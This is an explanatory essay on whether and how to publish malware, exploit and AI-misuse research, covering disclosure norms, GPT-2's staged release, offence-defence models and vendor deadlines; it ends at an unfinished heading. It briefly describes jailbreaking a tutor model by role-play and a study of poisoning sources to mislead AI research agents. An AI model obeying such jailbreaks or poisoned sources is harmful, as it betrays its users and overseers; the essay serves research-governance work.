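# Safeguards for Publishing Malware, Attack Code and Other Dangerous-Capability Research

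## What is released when dangerous research is published

Research on malware, flaws in computer systems and the misuse of AI models is dual-use, meaning that both defenders and attackers can use the knowledge it produces. A researcher who finds a way past a malware detector wants colleagues to check the finding and the detector's makers to act on it. The information they need to do this may also help attackers deliver malware.

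Researchers can usually publish some parts of a study and withhold others. The text of the paper reports that an attack works and explains, in varying detail, how. The other parts, which computer scientists call artefacts, include source code, data, malware samples, prompts, and the weights of a trained model (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). A team can publish the paper and withhold the code, or publish its test results and share the malware samples only with colleagues whose identity it has checked.

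### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. For example, a hotel safe might still open with its factory code. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability more formally as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability, such as a note giving the safe's factory code and the order in which to press the keys. A proof of concept is a working demonstration that an attack is possible, intended to show the problem rather than cause harm, such as a film of an empty safe being opened with that code. In software, the demonstration usually makes the target machine start its calculator program.

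Malware is software that adversaries use to compromise a system. CERT/CC points out that it need not contain an exploit. For example, a screensaver that secretly copies a user's address book doesn't need one, because someone installed it.

Machine learning has added two terms. An adversarial attack is an input or change designed to make a machine-learning system fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, gives the well-known example of small changes to an image of a stop sign that make a classifier label it as a speed limit sign. A jailbreak is a prompt or procedure that makes an AI model produce output it was trained to refuse. For example, an AI homework tutor trained not to give answers might give them when a pupil asks it to play the part of the answer sheet.

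The broadest term, "information hazard", comes from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, a note on the front door that accurately says the family is away until Sunday is an information hazard.

### What each part gives to whom

| Part of the study | To a defender | To a fellow researcher | To an attacker |
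|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the attack works | A warning | A result to test | Assurance that the search is worth the effort |
| Method | An idea of what to repair or block | Enough to rebuild the experiment, with work | The same, given the skill |
| Source code | A test to run on one's own systems | Exact replication | A tool that demands less skill |
| Training data | Material for building a detector | A check for errors in the data | Material for a rival model, or a view of what a detector has learned from |
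| Malware samples | Files to tune a detector on | A common test set | Working malware, or parts of it |
| Prompts | Test cases for a model's safeguards | The exact inputs | Text to paste in |
| Model weights | A model to examine for weaknesses | A model to study and modify | The capability, without the cost of training |

How much a release helps attackers depends on what they can already do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is released. A strong scientific insight most helps highly capable people who had almost reached it themselves. Code most helps less capable people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper, and weights most help those who cannot afford to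 train the model. A team that explains its method in full but withholds the code therefore hinders unskilled attackers and delays skilled ones.

Even a claim published without technical details carries some risk. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is all the guidance a prepared person needs. Sometimes showing that something can be done is enough. He also describes attention hazards, which arise when a paper singles out the most potent of the many ways to do harm. This shortens an adversary's search even if every fact in the paper was already public.

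Researchers can sort the parts of a study by whether they supply evidence or capability. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes levels of disclosure based on this distinction. At the most open level, everything is public, including code, data, the evaluation pipeline and aggregate results. At the next level, researchers redact the prompts, weights or attack details that would add to someone's capability. The proposal follows the drug industry, which publishes trial protocols and data on adverse events but not synthesis routes. *FORGE* (2026), a study of attacks that mislead AI research agents with poisoned sources, made a similar split. It released mainly evaluation code, aggregate results and a defence, printed its prompt templates only in abstracted form, and withheld the optimised attack material and the tools for making it. This limits replication, since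 outsiders can check how the team scored its attacks but cannot rerun the strongest ones.

In practice, researchers have no settled default for whether to release or withhold dangerous material. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that 27 released source code or prompts and 27 withheld them. Only four of the papers that released them took a concrete countermeasure, such as reporting a flaw, controlling access or giving defenders advice specific to language models. For the other 27, the review found no concrete countermeasure besides withholding.

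### The arguments for openness and for restraint

The main reason to share research artefacts is replication, because a reader who has only the text cannot tell whether an attack that beat a detector beat a good one. *ExploitBench* (2026) reproduces a submission rule under which each paper must list every artefact needed to evaluate its core contributions and explain why any of them cannot be shared. The rule encourages sharing partial, synthetic or redacted versions of those artefacts instead.

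Defenders also need attacks to test with. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) released two small sets of attack prompts, one of 17 and one of 60, so that organisations could measure their own AI applications against a published baseline. The paper judged that this benefit outweighed the marginal help to a sophisticated attacker. That judgment depends on the prompts containing no new technique and on the targets being synthetic stand-ins, which means the attacks would need adapting before they worked on a real system. The same argument would not fully apply to the release of a novel attack.

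Teaching raises the same issue. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) lists how to teach the use of penetration-testing tools (software for breaking into a system with its owner's permission) as one of the debates that have shaped the security field. Students learning to defend networks use much the same tools as attackers, so restricting access to this material makes defense harder to teach.

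The legal scholar Crootof (2019) observes in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that closed publication systematically favours large research institutions over small ones, and so risks concentrating control of the technology. An organisation may also overstate a danger to justify secrecy that suits it commercially. Crootof proposes that researchers who withhold work say publicly what the system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. Clumsy attempts at secrecy can draw attention to what they are meant to hide. Bostrom recalls that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, became a bestseller after the Thatcher government tried to ban it.

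The main argument for restraint is that publication cannot be undone, whereas a researcher who waits can still publish later. Crootof makes this argument but also warns that, because harms are impossible to predict in full, a strict rule of precaution would stop a great deal of useful work. Another argument is that openness helps when somebody can fix what the research exposes, and some weaknesses have no ready fix. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change.

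### Three traditions

People in computer security have argued about disclosure for decades. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a range of philosophies, from keeping everything private, through withholding the proof of concept while a fix spreads, to publishing everything. The common compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix the flaw, gives them time to do so, and publishes after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. Many people still call this "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC avoids the phrase because vendors apply the word "irresponsible" to publishing before a patch exists and finders apply it to slow patching. Official advice now leans against long secrecy. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American,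 British, Dutch and Japanese partners, tells suppliers to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since malicious actors may find the flaw themselves.

In machine learning, by contrast, early leaders deliberately created a norm of openness, according to Crootof, under which researchers share advances so that others can evaluate and build on them. Researchers post much new work online immediately, often with its source code. When they did withhold results, it was usually to protect intellectual property or to stay ahead of rivals.

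In biology the concern is pathogens, and the human body cannot be patched as software can. Some viruses still have no vaccine despite repeated attempts to make one, which weakens the usual claim that publication helps defenders. Governments and research institutions therefore developed the category of dual-use research of concern, which covers life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. They also adopted policies for overseeing this research, and oversight can begin before the experiment does. The United States replaced its policies in July 2026. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* notes that scholars have extended the category to AI.

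### An early call for norms in AI

In February 2018, 26 authors from universities, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere asked what AI should take from these older fields. Their report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), grew out of a workshop in Oxford. They raised the possibility of assessing risks before publishing work in areas of special concern, such as digital security and adversarial machine learning. They also asked whether researchers might share some results only with organisations that meet set criteria, whether a central provider could let customers use a model without handing it over, and whether AI needed its own confidential channel for reporting flaws.

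Brundage and colleagues put all this as questions and said they meant to start a discussion. They doubted that limiting the spread of code could fully succeed, because compliance would be imperfect and well-resourced actors could resort to espionage, but they thought a mix of measures could reduce the risk from less capable actors. They also warned against using misuse as an excuse for secrecy that was really motivated by competition.

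### The staged release of GPT-2

The first prominent trial came a year later, and three of the 2018 authors (Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei) helped run it. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could write coherent paragraphs, which was new. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated spam. The company published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

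*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Before the full release, four university groups studied the larger models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Readers in a Cornell survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that the model could be further trained to produce propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's output about 95 per cent of the time, which the company thought too low for the detector to be used alone.

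Reactions to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model were split, and both sides used terms from computer security. Some commentators accused the company of fear-mongering, and others proposed renaming it "ClosedAI". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release using the term "zero-day", which means a flaw that attackers can use before anyone has a fix. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that anyone determined could do it. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected in an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay before disclosing a software flaw is often only about a month.

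The vocabulary borrowed from software security fits GPT-2 poorly. A month's delay in software gives a vendor time to write a patch, which removes the flaw from every machine that installs it. GPT-2's nine-month delay allowed time to study the risk and for the public to grow warier of what it read, but there was no patch to wait for, and neither of those processes has a natural end point. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably has weaker security benefits in AI than in software, and that AI researchers should not apply lessons from vulnerability disclosure without testing them.

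OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored public forums and found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly by people with little technical understanding, but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could not detect activity by skilled criminal groups or states, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. It is also hard to tell from this result whether staging the release helped, because one would expect little activity on the forums either if the delay had worked or if the model had never been very dangerous.

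A staged release also lasts only until the file leaks. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman and colleagues had noted the trade-off in 2019: letting more partners study a model makes an early leak more likely.

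## Estimating whether a release helps attackers more than defenders

Before an institution chooses a safeguard, it has to judge whether a release would help attackers more than defenders. Scholars of war call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance. Shevlane and Dafoe applied the idea to individual pieces of knowledge and listed the factors that decide the balance. Their list covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, so a release that favours attackers on these factors may still be worth making.

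### The factors

A release adds little danger if attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway. Researchers often add that some other group would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude that argument and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their approach makes sense for setting a norm, since otherwise every group could justify publishing by pointing to the others, but it is harder to defend for a single team whose rivals will publish regardless. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) counts releases by competitors and foreign developers among the ways an adversary can obtain a capability.

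Attackers must also be able to understand and apply what they read. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical journals. The group built a basic laboratory and began growing the bacteria, but it never carried out the large-scale release it had planned. The journals evidently did not give al-Qaeda everything it needed.

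Defensive knowledge can help attackers too. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a detector for its output. When the team screened Grover's articles with the detector, the ones that passed were harder to detect, so forgers can use a public detector as a filter. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of adaptive malware, judged that publishing its own detector would help defenders more than attackers. It released the detector but withheld the working attack software, arguing that malware could evade detection only by looking harmless on eight measures at once. That argument is a reason to expect a net benefit, but the study did not measure one.

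A warning does little to help defenders who already know of the problem, as they probably do when a technology has one obvious misuse. Large platforms employ many AI researchers and may find an attack before outsiders do. A warning also helps only if people act on it, and academic incentives may draw researchers to other work. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that attack papers are easier to publish because one surprising failure is enough. A defence paper has to show that a method withstands every attack tried, and a later attack can overturn that result.

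Finally, for defenders to benefit, a fix has to exist and spread. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He knew of no simple and fully effective fix except giving up master keys, and owners around the world would have had to change their locks by hand. A website's owner, by contrast, can fix a flaw for every visitor at once.

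Shevlane and Dafoe advise comparing several forms of release and judging a line of research as a whole. Some critics thought GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because its text was hard to steer, but that soon began to change with later models.

### Are software flaws a misleading model?

Shevlane and Dafoe think software is a field that unusually favors defenders. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and updates install automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw on their own, so publishing it helps them less. Much AI misuse instead exploits social habits, which take a lot of time and effort to change.

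Their account of software now looks too favourable. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, cite an average of about 63 days to fix a flaw in the software sector. They also report that attackers, who can locate a flaw by comparing a program before and after a patch, now need hours rather than days or weeks to turn the patch into a working exploit. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repair work as a queue that grows without limit if AI finds flaws faster than staff can check, patch and test.

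Large vendors have so far kept up with the flaws that AI helps them find. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Compared with Chinese technology firms, which had no access, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the fixes.

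A patch also probably does not always remove the flaw. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair the same software. Their October study used five environments whose flaws had no public advisory or fix, so that agents could not look up the answers. Four contained flaws the team had investigated, and the fifth was a protocol variant the team had built. Seven AI systems had up to three hours per task. Fixed test programs scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and a repair also had to keep the software working.

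| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Attack led repair by 0.164 on average, but which one led depended on the software and the AI system. On 209 publicly known memory flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it exploited (175 against 161), mainly because it was weaker at attack, but the difference was statistically inconclusive. Repair also led in two other environments built around cryptographic weaknesses.

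In 92 of 524 test intervals, a different exploit worked after the AI agent's repair had stopped the original one, although some of these intervals covered unfinished work. In a separate experiment, an attacking agent that could read each patch before responding won 115 of 117 rounds. That figure overstates how often attackers bypass patches, because the attacker also won if the patch failed to build or broke the software. The results don't give a general success rate for attack or repair, because the team chose software it knew well and scored the two by different criteria. The patches were also written by AI agents, and a vendor's engineers may do better.

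Telling agents where in the code the flaw lay raised repair scores in three of the five environments and left the other two unchanged. In a smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, the same hints raised repair scores by 0.111 on average, while attack scores fell by 0.095. The whole repair gain came from one of nine matched pairs, so this is only weak evidence that publishing precise locations helps defenders more than attackers.

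Shevlane and Dafoe were right that AI researchers cannot assume publication favours defence, and software researchers cannot assume it either. In both fields, which side benefits more depends on whether a tested fix exists and how soon it reaches users.

### An illustration with three releases

The net harm of a release is the harm done by attackers it newly enables, minus the harm prevented by defenders who act on it. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

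Suppose 100 attackers could use a release, and each would break into ten systems a year if nobody were protected. Let *k* be the share of attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway, and *p* the share of systems that defenders protect because of the release. The newly enabled attackers cause 1,000 × (1 − *k*) × (1 − *p*) break-ins. Against the attackers who already had the knowledge, defenders prevent 1,000 × *k* × *p*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

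net harm = 1,000 × (1 − *k* − *p*).

| Release | *k* | *p* | Break-ins added | Break-ins prevented | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw with a patch | 0.30 | 0.80 | 140 | 240 | −100 |
| Flaw without a patch | 0.30 | 0.10 | 630 | 30 | +600 |
| Malware technique already in criminal use | 0.95 | 0.30 | 35 | 285 | −250 |

A release reduces harm when *k* and *p* add up to more than one. The number of attackers and the damage each does affect how much harm changes, but not whether it rises or falls. The two flaws differ only in *p*, and a release for the patched flaw would increase harm if defenders protected fewer than 70 per cent of systems. For the malware technique, *k* is so high that even a modest defensive response justifies publication.

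Timing can reverse the answer for the patched flaw. Suppose installation rises steadily and finishes after 63 days, as Landolt and colleagues assume. The share of protected systems averages only about 24 per cent over the first 30 days. With *k* still at 0.30, publishing an exploit on the day of the patch does net harm during that month, even if it does net good over the whole year. This is a reason to hold the exploit back while people install the patch.

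The form of the release also matters. Suppose the malware team publishes a ready-made tool instead of a description, and 200 people who lacked the skill to use the description start using the tool. There are now 300 attackers, of whom only 95 would have had the technique anyway. Break-ins rise from 950 to 2,100 a year, although the technique is the same and defenders respond just as well.

The calculation treats all attackers as equally capable and assumes that defenders would have done nothing without the release. It also assumes that attackers want to exploit the flaw, which is not true of most flaws. Mosk found evidence of real attacks on 1.4 to 2.4 per cent of flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, depending on the group of vendors. For the rest, the number of attackers is close to zero, so the decision whether to release matters much less.

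### Formal models of release

Economists and computer scientists have built models that add a sequence of events to the sum. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) analysed when a government should share information that might be useful to terrorists. Their answer depended on whether terrorists already had the information and whether openness would help the government find and fix weaknesses.

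Landolt and colleagues model the release of an AI model that can find and exploit flaws. This differs from publishing a paper, but the options are similar: release to everyone at once, to defenders first, or to nobody. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond. An AI laboratory moves first, then an attacker and a defender race over one to three flaws in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it.

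Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the AI model in use, and the expected wait in weeks is one divided by that chance. For Mythos Preview, the estimated chances are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. If both sides have Mythos, the attacker needs about 7.1 weeks on average to find a flaw and write an exploit (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). The defender needs about 10.2 weeks to find the flaw, write and test a patch, and ship it, which takes one week. An attacker limited to the older Claude Opus 4.6 has a 0.22 chance of finding a flaw and a 0.14 chance of writing an exploit each week, and so needs about 11.7 weeks. On average, a defender with Mythos finishes before that attacker.

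This is why giving defenders a head start does well in the model, while giving both sides a better tool does not. Withholding the AI model from everyone also creates no gap between attackers and defenders. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates at random, a defender-first release was the laboratory's best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of cases. For the Mythos release, with two flaws at stake, the best head start was 24 weeks, which lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

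The result assumes that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got and that the attacker cares only about causing damage, and it covers a single release over 48 weeks. Landolt and colleagues had no direct measurements of the weekly probabilities, so they used estimates from five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, who read benchmark results. The 24-week head start depends on the penalty for delay that they chose, so it is not a recommendation.

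The game also assumes that attackers cannot get the new model during the head start. Commey drops this assumption and lets them find substitutes, through theft for example, or from a rival developer. If attackers find substitutes at rate λ and selected defenders deploy protection at rate μ, the chance that a head start of length τ works is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose attackers need three months on average to find a substitute and defenders need two years to deploy protection. A one-year head start then lets defenders finish first only 11 per cent of the time, and even an unlimited one would barely improve those odds. Withholding delays only people who have no other way to get the capability, and sometimes these are mostly defenders. In Commey's model, release can still be worse if it brings in many casual attackers or causes irreversible losses.

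Project Glasswing is the closest thing to a field test of a defender-first release, and its early results are mixed. Mosk found that the firms with access disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. The extra disclosures therefore did not lead to a matching rise in attacks, but there was also no measurable fall of the kind the game predicts. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction, and attackers had probably prepared many of the post-launch exploits before the programme began.

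### The Meselson Center's procedure

An institution must also decide who makes the judgement and when. Atanda and colleagues wrote a procedure for the Meselson Center, the biosecurity group at the research organisation RAND. Under this procedure, the lead investigator assesses the project and the organisation's leadership decides. For difficult cases, leaders can convene a review body of internal and outside experts, whose advice is not binding.

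The investigator fills in a short form while drafting the proposal, which takes under half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to discover, create or amplify an information hazard. If not, the investigator can skip the other questions about hazards. Otherwise, the investigator describes the information, the harm it could do, who might exploit it and how severe the result would be, then proposes mitigations and a plan for sharing the findings. The form also covers benefits, including any use of the information to counter the harm it might cause.

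If a project is approved, the team fills in a second form of 16 questions, due within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint. This form covers how likely misuse is and whether anyone could prevent it, detect it early or trace it to its source. The team fills in both forms again before publication, because research can produce hazards that nobody expected.

The team scores likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, averages and adjusts the scores, and places the project on a five-by-five grid. Each risk group has a default response.

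| Risk group | Research | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Proceed | No restriction |
| Intermediate | Proceed | Publish without hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed | No public release; share only with selected people who need the results |
| Critical | Do not conduct | None |

In the paper's example, a study with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 falls in the intermediate group. The team would publish its results but leave out the methodology and sensitive datasets.

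The procedure's main strength is that it has teams consider release at the proposal stage, when they can still change the experiment rather than only cut material from a finished paper. Its grid is weaker because it scores risk but leaves the benefits to written answers. Two studies with the same score could have opposite effects if defenders can act on only one of them. Leaders are supposed to weigh the benefits before deciding, but they have no benefit score to compare with the risk score.

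Atanda and colleagues warn against relying on their grid for rare disasters, because it puts a probability of 0.01 per cent in the same band as one of 1 per cent, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. They recommend calculating expected harm directly in such cases. The procedure also covers only information, so a computer security group would have to add questions about code, malware samples and model weights.

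### The objection that such estimates are guesses

Nobody knows how many criminals would have found a flaw on their own, and reviewers' guesses tend to reflect their temperament. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a synthetic DNA maker, described this problem at an event recorded by the National Academies. His company and Microsoft had put a report on a pilot project through a long review of its publication risks. The reviewers' opinions varied widely with their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because a team can end up removing material until everyone is satisfied.

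The results of formal models also depend on which assumptions the analyst chooses to test. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy came out best in at least one. Tightly controlled access came out best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when he kept the assumptions within narrow ranges and in 32.3 per cent when he widened them.

But rough estimates are often enough to make a decision. In the illustration above, suppose reviewers of the unpatched flaw can say only that *k* is between 0.2 and 0.5 and *p* is between 0 and 0.2. The total is at most 0.7, so every reviewer should oppose publishing the exploit, even if they disagree about the exact values. For the patched flaw, with *k* in the same range and *p* between 0.6 and 0.9, the total is between 0.8 and 1.4, so the estimates do not settle the question. The reviewers then need to find out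 how quickly users are installing the patch, which the vendor may be able to tell them.

A team that withholds an exploit to be safe is still guessing, because it assumes that few attackers have the exploit and that few defenders would use it. Diggans called for a shared vocabulary and a structured way to defend such judgements. Writing down *k* and *p* separately would be a start, since two reviewers who disagree about publication could then see whether they disagree about the attackers or about the fix.

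## Warning those who can fix a flaw before publishing it

In the illustration of the patched flaw, publication reduced harm only if defenders protected at least 70 per cent of systems. Coordinated disclosure gives the people who write the patch a head start, which can raise the share of systems protected. It also delays publication, which is worthwhile only if defenders use the time and attackers don't learn of the flaw in the meantime.

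### From private report to publication

The finder starts by working out who can fix the flaw. For a commercial program, that is usually the vendor. This is harder for open-source software, because the people who write the code often do not deliver it to users. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, reaches most users through distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package it with other software and ship their own updates. According to an older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the kernel's security team only gets bugs fixed, while a private mailing list called linux-distros handles coordination between distributions. A finder who writes only to the kernel team has therefore not warned the distributions that deliver the patch to most users.

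The finder then sends a private report. Anthropic, whose AI models find flaws in open-source software in bulk, describes its process in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A human researcher generally confirms each finding first. Anthropic then says in the report whether AI discovered the flaw, and includes a candidate patch if it has one. Before sending many findings to one project, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace that the maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after the code) can sustain.

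Both sides then keep the flaw secret during an embargo. In practice the finder sets its maximum length and the two negotiate over exceptions. Anthropic may grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress as the deadline approaches. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about how serious the flaw is, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view.

During the embargo, developers write, test and release a patch. Users still have to install it, so many finders wait again before publishing the technical details.

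Some recipients never answer. Under its new policy, Anthropic turns to an external coordinator after 15 days without a reply. Coordinators such as CERT/CC may have a contact that the finder lacks. If the coordinator gets no answer either, Anthropic publishes when the deadline passes.

If a vendor refuses to fix the flaw, researchers still publish it at the deadline. Refusal is sometimes reasonable, since the bug may be in code that attackers can't normally reach. Publication at least lets users judge the risk themselves and switch off the affected feature.

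### The deadlines and the reasons for them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's convention as publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, popularized the 90-day limit. From 2021, its "90 + 30" rule gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 to install it.

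Both organisations changed their rules in November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would now publish on day 90 whether or not a patch existed, and that the limit would fall to 30 days in two steps. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a faster cut.

| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic |
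|---|---|---|
| Limit in December 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Planned limit | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | For reports from 1 January 2027: 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 days for others |
| Extra wait after a patch | None | 45 days before full technical details, falling to 30 |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days, with up to 7 more on request |
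| Other extra time | Rare exceptions, recorded publicly | 14 days on request; negotiated dates for critical infrastructure and changes to internet protocols |

According to Anthropic, the 90-day limit rested on the assumptions that people fixed software at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug soon. The wait after a patch gives users time to install it before detailed attack instructions become public. The limit drops to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps defenders uninformed. *Policy Pulse* (2026) notes that, since 11 September 2026, European law has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws to the authorities within 24 hours.

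Google no longer waits after a patch is released before publishing a flaw's details, because attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch almost at once. Silvanovich argues that holding back the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Google also switched to a fixed publication date to avoid having to agree with vendors on whether each bug counted as fixed. Project Zero's staff often had to write to a vendor several times to settle this, and they now find several flaws a week in products where they once found a few a year.

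The new rule changes what a vendor gains by working quickly. The next table shows how many days users have to install a patch before Google publishes. A negative number means Google publishes before the patch exists.

| Patch arrives on | 90 + 30 | 90-day rule | 60-day rule | 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Day 47 | 30 | 43 | 13 | −17 |
| Day 90 | 30 | 0 | −30 | −60 |

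Under the old rule, users had 30 days to install a patch, however quickly the vendor produced it. Now each day the vendor saves on the patch gives users another day to install it. For a vendor that needs 47 days, the current rule is more generous than the old one, and the pressure begins only with the 60-day limit.

Google and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should change the deadline for fixing it. Google applies one deadline to everything it reports, because severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic sets a shorter deadline for serious flaws. This pushes maintainers to fix these flaws first, but if they miss the deadline, these are also the first to become public without a patch.

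Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows publication before its deadline if the vendor asks for it or somebody else has already published the details. The team has granted exceptions for more time only five times in 12 years, including for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors that nobody could fix by updating a single program.

### What publication did before AI

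Studies that predate current AI models support both parts of the compromise, the pressure on vendors and the delay. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly vendors patched public flaws and secret ones. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was about two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Open-source projects patched faster than closed-source vendors. A finder who promised never to publish would give up this pressure on vendors.

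Publication also attracts attackers. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) searched records of the files downloaded by 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited a flaw before it was disclosed. It found 18 such flaws, which had been attacked for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

That multiple starts from a very small base, since attackers tend to use a secret flaw sparingly to keep it from being discovered. It also comes from flaws that attackers were already using, so it can't be applied to an ordinary bug that only the finder knows about. The 312 days matter as much for disclosure policy. A long embargo on these flaws would have protected nobody, because attackers were already using them.

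An earlier study, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), separated the effect of a patch from the effect of publication. It used honeypots, which are decoy computers that record break-in attempts. Attacks fell when a vendor patched a flaw that was already public, but when the patch was the first public sign of the flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers were already learning from patches 20 years ago, though it took skill and time.

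### How fast a patch becomes an exploit

Silvanovich writes that zero time between patch and exploitation is now "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". This is a planning assumption rather than a measured average, and Project Zero gives no data set to support it.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports one trial by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. He took newly released patches for React, a widely used tool for building websites, and had a working exploit 30 minutes later with help from a language model. The exploit could only make a site unavailable, and he ran it against a test application on his own computer. The trial covered one simple flaw, so it is little help in estimating how long a difficult one takes.

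Speed also matters only for flaws that someone wants to attack, and Mosk found evidence of attacks on only a small minority. But defenders can't reliably predict which flaws will be attacked. Two Linux flaws from the spring of 2026 were among those attacked.

### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

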